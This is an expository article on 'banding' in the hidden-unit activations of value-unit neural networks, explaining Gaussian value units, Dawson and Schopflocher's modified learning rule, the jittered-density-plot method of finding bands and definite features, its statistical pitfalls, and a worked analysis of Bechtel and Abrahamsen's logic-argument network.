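# Banding in the hidden-unit activations of value-unit networks

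## Value units and the difficulty of reading a trained network

Banding is a pattern in the internal activity of some small artificial neural networks. If a researcher records how strongly one internal unit responds to every item in the training set, the responses cluster at a few levels between zero and one, with gaps between the clusters. Items at the same level often share a feature that can be named. István Berkeley, a philosopher, and Michael Dawson, a psychologist, described the effect in 1995 with three colleagues, in *Density Plots of Hidden Unit Activations Reveal Interpretable Bands*. They had trained a network on elementary logic problems, using an unusual processing unit called the value unit. Bands attracted interest because trained networks were reputed to be nearly unreadable.

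### Layers, weights and training

An artificial neural network is a computer simulation of many simple, connected processing units. In a layered network, the input units encode a description of some item, usually as a string of ones and zeros, and the output units give the network's answer. The hidden units are between these two layers, and nobody assigns them a role in advance.

Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies any signal passing along it. Positive weights excite the receiving unit and negative weights inhibit it. The receiving unit adds up everything that arrives, and this sum is its net input. For inputs x₁ to xₙ and weights w₁ to wₙ:

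net = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

An activation function then turns the net input into the unit's activation, here a number between 0 and 1, which the unit passes on.

The weights come from training. The standard procedure, which Dawson (2018) also follows in *Connectionist Representation of Tonal Music*, starts with small random weights, so the first answers are mostly wrong. The training program presents a pattern, subtracts each output unit's activation from the desired one, and uses this error to change the weights slightly, so that the same pattern would produce less error next time. It repeats this for each pattern, often making many passes through the whole set. Hidden units have no desired activation, so the program uses backpropagation, which sends the output errors backward through the connections to calculate how much each hidden unit contributed to them. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams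 (1986) called their version the generalized delta rule in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, and noted that Parker and Le Cun had arrived at similar schemes the year before.

### The complaint about unreadable networks

Training a network produces weights that work but no explanation of why they work. One network in Dawson's book on music takes a chord and returns the next chord of a progression. It has 12 input units, 7 hidden units and 12 output units, and each unit connects to every unit in the next layer, for a total of 168 weights. Each hidden unit combines all 12 notes, each output unit combines all 7 hidden units, and both apply a nonlinear function. The contribution of any single weight therefore depends on most of the others.

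By around 1990 researchers were openly complaining about this. Mozer and Smolensky wrote in 1989 that if you open up a network, as with a brain, "all you can see is a big pile of goo". Robinson suggested in 1992 that "we may have to accept the inexplicable nature of mature networks". Berkeley quotes both remarks in *What the #$*%! is a Subsymbol?* and also cites McCloskey's 1991 conclusion that if nobody can interpret trained networks in detail, the networks are not theories of human cognition, simulations of theories, or even demonstrations of specific theoretical points.

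Training a network to sort valid arguments from invalid ones does not by itself show that a system can do the job without rules of logic. Networks with enough hidden units can in principle learn any classification, as Dawson (2013) points out in *Mind, Body, World*, so one more success is not very surprising. Until someone has looked inside the network, the absence of rules is also only an assumption, because the network may have learned something very like them.

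Dawson makes the same point in *Artificial Neural Networks and Music*, the second chapter of the music book. He describes the 1980s as a period of "gee whiz" connectionism, the school that models the mind with such networks, when it was enough to show that a network could do something people had thought only a rule-following program could do. Once the novelty had worn off, networks that nobody had interpreted were examples of what Dutton and Starbuck had named Bonini's paradox in 1971, in which a simulation is as hard to understand as the thing it simulates.

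Some researchers who built networks for music did not consider the opacity a fault. They hoped to capture regularities of style too vague for any formal rule, and on that view an unreadable network was to be expected. Dawson replies that a network is a mathematical function from numbers to numbers, so any regularity it has captured is already formal, and the remaining work is to find it and put it into words. This seems right, though the description may be long.

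### Sigmoid units and value units

How readable a network turns out to be depends partly on its activation function. The usual choice in the connectionist work of the period was the logistic function, whose graph is an S-shaped curve:

f(net) = 1 / (1 + exp(−net + θ))

Here θ is the unit's bias, which works like a threshold. Activation is 0.5 when net input equals θ, and approaches 1 far above it and 0 far below it. This type of unit is a sigmoid unit, which Dawson calls an "integration device". He remarks that when θ is 0, a net input of 6 has practically the same effect as a net input of 600.

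A value unit has a bell-shaped curve instead, a form of the Gaussian:

G(net) = exp(−π(net − μ)²)

A value unit's activation reaches its maximum of 1 when net input equals μ and falls on both sides. It drops to 0.5 at a distance of about 0.47 from μ and is below 0.01 beyond about 1.21. A sigmoid unit's activation rises from 0.1 to 0.9 over a change in net input of about 4.4, whereas a value unit's does so over about 0.67, then falls back toward 0 if net input keeps rising.

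### Exclusive-or with a single unit

The standard illustration of the difference is exclusive-or, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Two input units feed one output unit, with true coded as 1 and false as 0.

A single sigmoid unit cannot compute XOR. It must turn on when only one input is on, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, where w₁ and w₂ are the input weights and θ is the threshold. It must stay off when both inputs are off and its net input is 0, so θ > 0. Then w₁ + w₂ > 2θ > θ, so the unit also turns on when both inputs are on, although XOR requires it to be off.

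The usual remedy is a hidden unit. Dawson's 2013 book describes a version with all-or-none units, which switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold. The output unit has a threshold of 0.5 and receives each input with a weight of 1, so without the hidden unit it would turn on whenever at least one input was on. The hidden unit receives the same two inputs but has a threshold of 1.5, so it turns on only when both are on. It then sends the output unit a signal with a weight of −2, which reduces the output unit's net input to 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and keeps it off.

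One value unit does the same job alone, with both weights at 1 and μ at 1:

| First input | Second input | Net input | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.04 |

The problem is also of interest outside logic. Dawson (2008), in *Connectionism and Classical Conditioning*, pairs it with negative patterning, an animal-learning procedure in which either of two cues alone brings a reward but both together do not.

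A single value unit can also fail on a problem that a single sigmoid unit solves easily, such as ordinary "or", which is true for either input or both. In his music networks, Dawson counts a response as correct if activation is at least 0.9 where the answer should be "on" and at most 0.1 where it should be "off". The net input must therefore lie within about 0.18 of μ for "on" patterns and at least 0.86 away for "off" patterns. For "or", the net inputs w₁, w₂ and w₁ + w₂ must all fall within 0.18 of μ, which is possible only if μ is within 0.55 of zero. But with both inputs off, the net input is zero, which must be at least 0.86 from μ, so a single value unit cannot meet this standard.

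### Strips and balls

If we plot each input pattern as a point, with one axis for each input unit, the four exclusive-or patterns are the corners of a square. A sigmoid unit makes one straight cut through this space, with the unit on to one side and off to the other. No single straight cut separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair.

A value unit makes two parallel cuts and is active between them. In the exclusive-or example, its activation exceeds 0.5 wherever the two inputs add up to something between 0.53 and 1.47. That region is a diagonal strip containing the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), with the other two corners outside it on opposite sides. With three inputs the edges of the strip become parallel planes, and with more inputs they become hyperplanes, the higher-dimensional equivalent. The weights set the strip's direction and width, since doubling every weight and μ halves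 the width.

The strip has no ends, because changes in two inputs that cancel each other leave net input and activation unchanged, however far the point moves. Dawson explains in the 2013 book that when μ is 0, every pattern at right angles to the weight vector produces maximum activation, and those patterns fill a hyperplane. The bell curve is also symmetrical, so when μ is 0, reversing the sign of every weight into a value unit leaves its responses unchanged. Anyone reading the weights directly has to allow for this symmetry.

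Value units are easy to confuse with radial basis units, which often use a Gaussian too, but the two apply the curve to different quantities. A radial basis unit applies it to the distance between the input pattern and a stored centre point. It is therefore active inside a ball around that centre, and the patterns that strongly activate it all resemble one another. Unlike a value unit, a single radial basis unit cannot solve exclusive-or. From any point in the plane, the squared distances to (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same sum as the squared distances to (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a ball that contains the first two corners must also contain at least one of the other two.

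### Where the name comes from

Dawson takes the names of both kinds of unit from the computer scientist Dana Ballard. Ballard's *Cortical connections and parallel processing* (1986) argues that the cortex must do a great deal at once, because neural processing is only about a hundred times as fast as the quickest complex behaviour, which leaves little time for long chains of steps. The paper proposes "value unit encoding", a way of representing small sets of parameters that gives parallel access to many different values. For example, the orientation of a line could be represented by a single unit whose activation rises with the angle (a variable unit), or by a row of units that each respond to a narrow range of angles (value units). The row can represent several candidate angles at the same time.

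Barnden (1986), in *Connectionist value units*, thought the comparison was unfair because it set a large population of value units against one variable unit. Several variable units could also hold several values, or copies of the same value for different processes to use, whereas processes that share one value unit risk interfering with each other. Barnden also asked where the weights into value units come from. If many units do similar jobs at different positions, either experience has to exercise each one enough or something has to keep their weights consistent.

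The dispute was about how the cortex represents quantities, and little of it applies to the networks in which Berkeley and Dawson found bands. Those networks do share the narrow tuning of Ballard's units. But a unit in Ballard's scheme stands for a particular value of a known parameter, while a hidden unit in a trained value-unit network responds most strongly to a particular net input, which is a weighted sum whose meaning, if it has any, is still to be discovered.

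### The 1992 learning rule

Dawson and his colleague Don Schopflocher had to alter backpropagation to train such networks. They published the altered method in 1992 in *Modifying the Generalized Delta Rule to Train Networks of Non-monotonic Processors for Pattern Classification*. "Non-monotonic" means that a unit's activation rises and then falls as its net input grows.

Ordinary backpropagation multiplies each unit's error by the slope of its activation function at the current net input. In the tails of a Gaussian, that slope quickly approaches zero. At a distance of 2 from μ it is about 0.00004, while a sigmoid unit's slope at the same distance from its threshold is about 0.1. If a value unit should be on for some pattern but its net input is 2 away from μ, its weights barely change even though its error is nearly as large as possible.

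Training tends to push units into this position. With small starting weights and μ at 0, nearly every pattern begins close to the peak, so the unit is on for almost everything. In many classification tasks, each output unit should be off for most patterns. Training on those patterns changes the weights to move their net inputs away from the peak. Because all patterns share the same weights, the few for which the unit should stay on move away too. Once those few are far down the side of the curve, the slope is too small to bring them back. Training then stalls with the unit off for every pattern, which is correct for most of them.

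Dawson and Schopflocher added a second term to the quantity that training reduces. If t is the desired activation of an output unit and a its actual activation, the total error is

E = ½ Σ (t − a)² + ½ Σ t(net − μ)²

with both sums running over the output units. The first term is the ordinary one. The second measures how far net input lies from the peak, and it counts only where t is 1, because multiplying by t removes it for patterns that should leave the unit off. For a weight from a unit with activation x, the change becomes

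Δw = ε [(t − a)G′(net) − t(net − μ)] x

where ε is a small learning rate and G′ is the slope of the Gaussian. In the stalled case, with net input 2 above μ, the first part inside the brackets is about −0.00004 and the second is −2. The slope does not scale the second part, and the pull toward the peak gets stronger as the distance grows.

The extra term does not change the goal of training. For a pattern that should turn the unit on, both terms reach zero when net input equals μ and activation is 1. The extra term cannot be applied directly to hidden units, because they have no target value t. They receive a share of the output error through their connections, and their own slope still scales it, so a hidden unit that has drifted far from its peak on every pattern remains hard to move.

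Berkeley credits the 1992 paper with evidence of faster learning and better generalization (correct answers on patterns outside the training set), "under certain conditions". Dawson later wrote that value-unit networks learn much faster than sigmoid networks on many problems, and tend to need fewer hidden units when the problem is complex. One would expect them to need fewer, because a value unit makes two cuts where a sigmoid unit makes one. Generalization is harder to predict from the geometry. Most unfamiliar patterns fall outside a narrow strip, so the unit stays off for them, which helps when "off" is the right response and hurts when it is not.

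Dawson considers the most important advantage of value units to be that their networks are easier to interpret. He attributes this to tuning, since a value unit responds to particular combinations of input features, while a sigmoid unit in effect turns on once enough features are present.

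## How bands and their shared features are found

Anyone can test Dawson's claim about interpretability on a small network, using the procedure from the 1995 paper. Berkeley sets it out in five steps:

1. Train a network of value units on the problem.
2. Freeze the weights, present every training pattern again, and record each hidden unit's activation for each pattern.
3. Draw a jittered density plot for each hidden unit.
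4. Mark the bands in each plot.
5. List the definite features of each band.

A computer can do most of this. Marking the bands takes judgment, and several of the method's weak points trace back to it.

### Recording and plotting the activations

Training ends when the network gets every pattern right. In *Coarse Coding in Value Unit Networks*, Piercey and Dawson (1999) trained a network to answer questions about family relationships, such as "Who is Victoria's father?". They stopped after 2,734 passes, when every output unit was within 0.1 of its target on all 312 questions. Bands therefore describe how a network handles training patterns it has already learned, and the procedure does not cover other patterns.

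Berkeley compares the second step to single-cell recording, in which a physiologist measures one neuron's activity while presenting a series of stimuli to an animal. Dawson and Medler (1996), in *Of Mushrooms and Machine Learning*, call it "wiretapping" the hidden units. The modeller's job is much easier than the physiologist's, because a physiologist can reach only some of the neurons and try only some of the stimuli. In a small network, the modeller records every hidden unit's response to every training pattern. The weights no longer change, so the same pattern always produces the same activation in a given unit.

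The result is a table of activations with a row for each pattern and a column for each hidden unit. Each column becomes one plot, with a dot for each pattern. The dot's horizontal position, from 0 to 1, shows the activation the pattern produced. Its height is random, so that patterns with the same activation don't land on top of one another and look like a single dot. Dawson and Medler, whose plots have 8,124 dots each, credit the technique to a 1983 book on statistical graphics by Chambers, Cleveland, Kleiner and Tukey.

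### Bands and definite features

A band is a cluster of dots in one of these plots, separated from the other clusters by gaps. Each band belongs to a single hidden unit, so in a network with ten hidden units every pattern falls into ten bands, one per unit. Berkeley labels each unit's bands with letters, starting from the lowest activation.

A definite feature is a property shared by every pattern in a band, and it comes in two kinds:

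- A unary definite feature is an input bit that has the same value in every pattern in the band.
- A binary definite feature is a pair of input bits with a perfect correlation across the band. The two bits are always equal (a correlation of 1) or always opposite (a correlation of −1).

An invented example has both. A hidden value unit receives four input bits, a, b, c and d, with weights of 0.5, −0.5, 2 and 0, and its preferred net input μ is 0. The training set has eight patterns:

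| Pattern | a | b | c | d | Net input | Activation | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.00 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.00 | A |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.00 | A |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.46 | B |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.46 | B |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | C |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | C |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | C |

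Band A has one definite feature, the unary feature c = 1. Band C has one unary and one binary feature, since c is always 0 and a always equals b. In band B, c is always 0, d is always 1, and a and b are always opposite. The feature d = 1 is accidental, because the weight from d is 0, so d cannot affect this unit and just happens to be on in both of the band's patterns.

Thousands of patterns are too many to search by eye, so Dawson and Medler calculate the mean and standard deviation of each input bit within a band, and the correlations between bits. A standard deviation of 0 identifies a unary feature, and the mean gives its value. A correlation of 1 or −1 identifies a binary feature. Bits that are constant within the band appear only among the unary features, because their correlations with other bits are undefined (the formula would divide by zero).

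The definition requires every pattern in a band to have the feature, but patterns outside the band may have it too, as c = 0 does in both B and C. In the kinship network of Piercey and Dawson, one hidden unit has a band of 156 questions, none of which asks for an aunt or an uncle. But 288 of the 312 training questions ask for neither, so this description does not explain why these 156 ended up together. Another unit has a band of 156 questions that all ask for a male relative, and they are the only such questions in the training set. Counting the patterns outside a band that match its description takes little effort and shows whether the description distinguishes the band from the other patterns.

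### Plotting activation or net input

Cengiz Gunay and Berkeley built MATLAB software for this kind of analysis, called ANNAP (Artificial Neural Networks Analysis Project). The plotting page of its June 2000 manual, *Observing Hidden Unit Activations* (Gunay, 2000), describes two displays, the jittered density plot and the histogram. The histogram divides the range into bins and counts the patterns in each, so it shows how many patterns a band holds more clearly than a density plot does where dots overlap densely. But its bins can hide a narrow gap. If each bin is 0.1 wide, two bands at 0.03 and 0.11 fill neighbouring bins and look continuous.

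ANNAP can also draw either display from a unit's net input instead of its activation. For a value unit, the two versions can look quite different because the bell curve is symmetrical. In the invented example, patterns 4 and 5 share band B, but a plot of net input would separate them because their net inputs are 0.5 and −0.5. That plot would also spread band A over net inputs of 1.5, 2 and 2.5, which all produce activations near zero.

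Whether to plot activation or net input depends on what the researcher wants to know. Output units receive only activations, so a plot of activation shows every distinction that the rest of the network can use. Net input helps explain how a band formed, particularly whether it combines patterns from both sides of the peak.

### Where a band ends

Berkeley calls identifying bands "arguably the most crucial step" of the analysis, but gives no rule for it. Neither do Dawson and Medler, nor Piercey and Dawson. The ANNAP manual implies that researchers set the edges of bands by hand. *Generate Inputs Sets* (Gunay, 2000) presents banding and clustering as two ways to group input patterns before looking for what they share. Gunay's page on clustering, *k-Means Clustering Analysis* (2000), recommends an algorithm that groups patterns by all hidden units at once, on the grounds that setting activation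 ranges by hand becomes impossible with many units.

As late as 1999, McCaughan, Medler and Dawson wrote in *Internal representation in networks of nonmonotonic processing units* that banding was well documented but that nobody had formalized the properties behind it. Without a theory of where the gaps between bands should fall, researchers had to rely on the plot alone.

The gaps between bands are often wide enough that any two people would draw the same edges. But one hidden unit in the logic network has two bands with mean activations of 0.03 and 0.11, close enough that someone working from a small printed plot might take them for one. For another unit, Berkeley lists bands of 456, 12 and 86 patterns, which add up to 554, and does not account for the other 22 patterns in the training set. Those patterns may fall between bands, or there may be a misprint.

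The placement of band edges affects which shared features the last step can find. Any feature shared by a whole band is also shared by every part of it, so splitting a band keeps its shared features and may reveal more. Merging bands can remove shared features. If we treat bands B and C of the invented example as one, the relation between a and b disappears and only c = 0 is left. A researcher who keeps splitting bands until features appear will always find some, because every bit is constant in a band of one pattern.

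Dawson and Zimmerman's later paper, *Interpreting the Internal Structure of a Connectionist Model of the Balance Scale* (2003), gives an explicit rule for a related problem: choosing how many clusters to use when grouping patterns by all hidden units together. They chose the smallest number for which all the patterns in each cluster produced the same output, which was seven. This rule does not work for bands because patterns in one band of one unit often need different outputs, as with the 156 questions about male relatives, which have many different answers. A usable rule for bands might set a minimum gap width before anyone looks at the features, and it would take little work to apply.

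### Bands with no definite feature

Some bands have no definite features. In the logic network these bands usually appeared near zero activation, and Berkeley and colleagues concluded that they held the patterns to which the unit's other bands were not sensitive. This is plausible, because a pattern's net input can fall above or below μ by any amount and for any combination of reasons, so the patterns in such a band need not share any bits. The largest such band in the kinship network holds 240 of the 312 questions.

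An empty list of features does not mean that the analysis has failed, as long as the unit's other bands have some features. An activation near zero is still informative because it rules out those other bands.

A hidden unit with no interpretable structure in its activations may be idle. Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005), in *Functional localization and double dissociations*, recorded and clustered the activations of a network with 16 hidden value units, and found no interpretable structure in three of them. They then disabled each hidden unit in turn by forcing its activation to zero. Disabling any of those three did not substantially harm the network's performance. Adding this kind of test to the five steps is useful because one cannot tell from the plots alone whether a unit is idle or does something obscure.

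### Bands described with "or" and "if"

Piercey and Dawson describe 38 bands in the kinship network, and half the descriptions contain an "or". Whether such a description follows from definite features depends on how the inputs are coded. Nine input bits identify a person and twelve stand for relationships, with exactly one of the twelve on for each question. One band contains questions about the mother or the father of a particular woman in each family tree. This description is a combination of definite features because the bits for her position in the tree are constant, ten relationship bits are always 0, and the bits for "mother" and "father" are always opposite.

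Another band contains all the questions about families 2, 3 and 4, whose codes are 010, 011 and 100. The only definite feature these codes share is that their first two bits are opposite, which is also true of family 5's code, 101. The published description is correct, but it is more specific than any description based on the two definitions alone, so it must come from looking at the patterns. This is also the unit's near-zero band, and the "or" in the description just lists the families that are not in the unit's other three bands.

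Dawson and Medler describe a more elaborate case in a network that classifies mushrooms as edible or inedible. Their description of one band takes up most of a paragraph and includes conditions. If a mushroom in the band has bruises, its gills are crowded, and if not, they are closely spaced. This is an ordinary binary feature if one bit codes bruising and another codes crowded gills. Another condition involves more than two bits: if the mushroom smells foul or of almond, its spore print is brown, green or orange.

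Descriptions like these weaken the claim that a band is interpretable, because any set of patterns can be described with enough "or"s, if only by listing its members. A twelve-word description that fits 156 patterns and no others is a discovery about the network, unlike one nearly as long as the list of patterns. None of these papers limits how long a description can be.

### How often chance produces a definite feature

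We can estimate how many accidental features, like d = 1 in the invented example, to expect in a real analysis. The logic network has 14 input bits. Suppose that each bit is on or off with equal probability, independently of the others, and that a band is a random group of n patterns. The probability that a given bit is 1 in all n patterns is (1/2)ⁿ, and the probability that it is 0 in all of them is the same, so the probability that it is constant is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. The expected number of spurious unary features is therefore 14 × 2 × (1/2)ⁿ.

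The probability is the same for a pair of bits to be always equal or always opposite, but 14 bits make 91 pairs, so spurious binary features are more than six times as common:

| Patterns in the band | Expected spurious unary features | Expected spurious binary features |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.2 |
| 12 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

On these assumptions, a band of 6 patterns would normally have about three meaningless definite features, nearly all of them binary, while a band of 12 would have almost none. The patterns in a single band of 24 random patterns would have practically no chance of sharing a feature, but splitting that band into four bands of 6 would produce about 13 meaningless features in total.

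Real training sets are not random, however, because researchers build them from problems with rules and code them in ways that make some bits rarer than others or tie bits together. This mostly makes spurious features more common. A bit is least likely to be constant by accident when it is on half the time. In the logic problems, for example, two bits code the connective as 01, 11 or 10, so each is on in two thirds of the patterns. Such a bit has about a 9% chance of being constant in a random group of 6 patterns, compared with 3% for a balanced bit.

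In the kinship problem the effect is much larger. Each question turns on only one of the 12 relationship bits, so 6 questions can turn on at most 6 of them, and at least 6 bits must be 0 throughout. Any group of 6 questions therefore has at least 6 unary definite features, and a random group has about 7 among the relationship bits alone. If those 12 bits were independent and balanced, the average would be below 0.4. Larger bands can also have such features by chance, since a random group of 24 questions still has nearly 2.

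Another problem is that repetition in the training set can make input bits constant within a band even if the hidden unit does not respond to them. The kinship network's training set contains six family trees of identical shape, so a hidden unit that ignores which family a question is about must produce the same activation for all six versions of the question. The network's smallest bands have 6 patterns, and one of them contains "Who is Victoria's brother?" and its counterparts in the other five families. These patterns amount to one observation repeated six times, and 18 of their 21 input bits are constant.

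However, the structure of a training set can also be evidence that a band is meaningful. This band contains all six versions of one question and nothing else, and the odds against drawing such a group at random from 312 questions are more than ten billion to one. Its membership is not due to chance, but it remains unclear which of the 18 constant bits are responsible.

A better baseline than the table would be to draw many random groups of the same size as the band from the actual training set and count their definite features. Neither Berkeley nor Piercey and Dawson report doing this. It would hardly change the conclusions for the large bands in the logic network, since 192 patterns would not share a connective by chance. For small bands, it would show how many of the listed features could be due to chance. The weights into the unit would help narrow the list further, because any bit with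 a weight near zero can be removed.

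## What the bands showed in the logic network

Descriptions of bands are easy to check in the logic network because its training set is small and regular. The set has 576 short arguments built from twelve forms, so a reader can calculate how many arguments fit a description and compare that with the number in the band.

### The 576 arguments

William Bechtel and Adele Abrahamsen devised the problems for their textbook *Connectionism and the Mind*, first published in 1991. In the second edition (Bechtel and Abrahamsen, 2002), they trace the idea to Bechtel's logic classes. Students who had read the rules and heard them explained still made many mistakes, and some changed right answers to wrong ones while correcting their own homework. Practice on a computer that reported each error immediately helped more. Many students copied out templates of the argument forms and compared each question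 with them, then gradually stopped needing the templates. To Bechtel, this looked like learning to recognize patterns, which networks do well.

Half of the twelve forms are valid, and each valid form has an invalid counterpart:

| Type | Valid form | Invalid form |
|---|---|---|
| Modus ponens | If p then q; p; therefore q | If p then q; q; therefore p |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q; therefore not p | If p then q; not p; therefore not q |
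| Alternative syllogism 1 | p or q; not p; therefore q | p or q; p; therefore not q |
| Alternative syllogism 2 | p or q; not q; therefore p | p or q; q; therefore not p |
| Disjunctive syllogism 1 | Not both p and q; p; therefore not q | Not both p and q; not p; therefore q |
| Disjunctive syllogism 2 | Not both p and q; q; therefore not p | Not both p and q; not q; therefore p |

Some of these labels are unusual. Most logic textbooks call the alternative syllogism a "disjunctive syllogism" and the invalid form of modus ponens "affirming the consequent". Bechtel and Abrahamsen acknowledge that they could as easily have classified that fallacy as an invalid form of modus tollens.

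We turn a form into an argument by replacing p and q with two of the letters A, B, C and D, each with or without a "not". There are 12 ordered pairs of different letters and 4 ways to place the negations, so each form produces 48 arguments and the twelve forms produce 576. Double negatives cancel, so if p stands for "not A", then "not p" is A.

Below, "first letter" and "second letter" refer to the two letters in the first premise. A letter is negative if "not" comes before it and positive otherwise. Two letters have the same sign if both are negative or both are positive.

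Every argument in the set uses exactly two letters, and each appears twice. In 288 of the arguments, the second premise repeats the first letter and the conclusion repeats the second letter. In the other 288, these are reversed. The conclusion never introduces a new letter. This regularity matters later because it makes some conditions that a logician would insist on true of every argument.

### From argument to input code

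Each letter takes two input bits (A is 01, B is 10, C is 11 and D is 00), plus a third bit that is 1 if the letter is negative. Four letter positions therefore take 12 bits, and the connective takes the other two. The argument "If A then not C; A; therefore not C" is a valid modus ponens. Bechtel and Abrahamsen's own example, "If A then not C; not C; therefore A", is invalid.

| Argument | First letter | Connective | Second letter | Second premise | Conclusion | Correct output |
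|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 0 01 | 11 | 1 11 | 0 01 | 1 11 | 01 1 |
| Invalid | 0 01 | 11 | 1 11 | 1 11 | 0 01 | 01 0 |

The first two output units give the type of argument (01 for modus ponens, 10 for modus tollens, 11 for alternative syllogism, 00 for disjunctive syllogism), and the third is on if the argument is valid. The two input codes contain the same groups of bits, with the last two groups swapped. A network has to respond to how bits in different positions relate to tell the two codes apart.

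Bechtel and Abrahamsen first tried the problems on a network of sigmoid units with two layers of ten hidden units. *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (Bechtel, 1994) reports that after 3,000 passes through 192 of the arguments, the network got all of them right. It also got 139 of another 192 that it had not seen right, or 72% (both published accounts print 76%). Guessing would get one in eight right. After further training on all 384 of these arguments, it got 161 of the last 192 right, or 84%. So a network can learn the task and apply some of what it learns to new arguments. But Bechtel and Abrahamsen did not analyse the hidden units, and said they could not determine how the network solved the problem without doing so.

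The 1995 network had the same inputs and outputs but only one hidden layer, of ten value units, which Berkeley numbers 0 to 9. Its training set was all 576 arguments.

### A unit that responds to the connective

Hidden unit 8 has the simplest bands in the network:

| Band | Patterns | Mean activation | Connective bits | Connective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 192 | 0.03 | 01 | or |
| B | 192 | 0.11 | 11 | if...then |
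| C | 192 | 0.82 | 10 | not both |

Each connective appears in four of the twelve forms, which gives 4 × 48 = 192 arguments. Each band therefore contains every argument with its connective and no others. The letters and negations may shift the unit's activation slightly, but never enough to move an argument into another band. Berkeley calls the unit a connective detector.

The band of unit 8 identifies an argument's connective. Every "or" argument is an alternative syllogism and every "not both" argument is a disjunctive syllogism, so the band determines the type of 384 of the 576 arguments. The remaining "if...then" arguments could be either modus ponens or modus tollens. The band gives no information about validity, because each band has 96 valid arguments and 96 invalid ones.

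It is less clear how much of this the output units can use. They are value units too, and the net input to one of them has to change by about 0.67 to take it from clearly on (0.9) to clearly off (0.1). Unit 8's activation differs by only 0.08 between "or" and "if...then", so it would need a weight of about 8 to switch an output unit by that difference alone. The difference between "if...then" and "not both" is 0.71, for which a weight of about 1 is enough. Unit 8 may therefore mainly detect "not both", while "or" and "if...then" are separated mostly by other units. Other units could do this, since Bechtel and Abrahamsen report that eight of the ten were sensitive to the connective, but Berkeley's account does not include the outgoing weights needed to confirm it.

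### Units with mixed bands

Unit 8 is the easiest to explain but, as Berkeley says, not particularly typical. He found it hard to choose a single label for many of the other units, because a band often had a complicated set of features, and these differed a lot between bands in the same unit.

Unit 7 is fairly simple but already shows this mixture. Its activations cluster around 0.06, 0.54 and 0.99. According to Bechtel and Abrahamsen, the middle band contains the "if...then" and "or" arguments, while the outer two depend on "not both" "and/or" the sign of the second letter. Taken literally, the "and/or" makes the bands overlap, since an "if...then" argument with a negative second letter would belong in both the lowest band and the middle one. The bands come apart if we read it as "and":

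- around 0.06: "not both" with a negative second letter (96 arguments)
- around 0.54: "if...then" or "or", whatever the sign of the second letter (384 arguments)
- around 0.99: "not both" with a positive second letter (96 arguments)

The bell curve supports this reading. At an activation of 0.54, net input is 0.44 away from the unit's preferred value μ. Suppose that making the second letter negative moves net input from 0.44 on one side of μ to 0.44 on the other, a shift of about 0.89. Because the curve is symmetrical, the activation does not change. For a "not both" argument with a positive second letter, net input starts very close to μ, with an activation of 0.99. The same shift should reduce the activation to 0.06 or 0.12, depending on which side of μ net input started, and the reported figure is 0.06. A single fixed weight can therefore make the unit respond strongly to a negation with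 one connective and not at all with the other two.

Berkeley chose unit 3 to show how complicated the bands could be:

| Band | Patterns | Median activation | Definite features |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 456 | 0.00 | none |
| B | 12 | 0.81 | The connective is "or"; the first letter is negative and reappears in the conclusion; the second letter reappears in the second premise; the second premise and the conclusion are both positive |
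| C | 86 | 0.99 | The first letter reappears in the conclusion; the second letter reappears in the second premise |

A match between letters is a combination of binary definite features. Each letter takes two bits, so "the first letter reappears in the conclusion" means that each of the first letter's bits always equals the corresponding bit in the conclusion. The band does not depend on which letter is repeated.

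The description of band B is exact. An "or" argument in which the conclusion repeats the first letter must be an alternative syllogism of the second kind. If the first letter is negative and the conclusion positive, the argument must be the invalid form. Since the second premise is positive, the second letter must be positive too. That leaves arguments such as "Not A or B; B; therefore A". The training set has 12 of these, one for each ordered pair of letters, which matches the 12 patterns in band B.

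Band C fails the same test, because its published description is true of every argument in the band but can't be used to predict which arguments fall there. The two features it lists amount to one, since in this training set either match guarantees the other. That arrangement of letters occurs in 288 arguments, so even after excluding the 12 in band B, well over 150 arguments fit the description without being in band C. Something else must separate them from the arguments in the band, probably a combination of connective and signs that no single constant bit or pair of bits can express.

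The regularity of the training set also suggests why 22 patterns are missing from Berkeley's counts for this unit. The arguments come in blocks of 12 that are identical except for their letters. If unit 3 responds only to whether letters match, and not to which letters they are, it should put a whole block in the same band, so each band's count should be a multiple of 12. The counts of 456 and 12 are, but band C's count of 86 is not. If the other two counts are right and no patterns fall between bands, band C should have 108 patterns, which is a multiple of 12. A misprint therefore seems more likely than 22 arguments that belong to no band, though more than one count could be wrong.

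### One list of bands for modus ponens

We can describe the network's response to an argument as a list of ten bands, one per unit. Berkeley and his colleagues found that every valid modus ponens argument gave the same list, with band B in units 2, 7 and 8 and band A in the other seven. (Berkeley's explanation of the list puts unit 1 in band B, which contradicts the list and is probably a slip.) The 48 valid modus ponens arguments use every ordered pair of letters and every combination of signs, and the bands don't reflect any of those differences.

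The valid argument from before, "If A then not C; A; therefore not C", has connective bits 11, so unit 8 has an activation around 0.11. Unit 7 is near 0.54, as it is for any "if...then" argument. Unit 3 is near 0, because its other two bands require the first letter to reappear in the conclusion, and here it reappears in the second premise. The other seven units fall into the bands on the list, and the output units turn these ten activations into 0, 1 and 1, the code for a valid modus ponens.

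The invalid argument "If A then not C; not C; therefore A" has the same first premise, so units 7 and 8 stay in the same bands. The difference between the two answers has to come from the other units. The three units described above contribute little to the rule. Unit 3's band has no definite features, unit 7's only rules out "not both", and unit 8's identifies the connective as "if...then", which modus tollens arguments also use. The rest of the network's rule must come from the seven units whose band tables Berkeley does not include.

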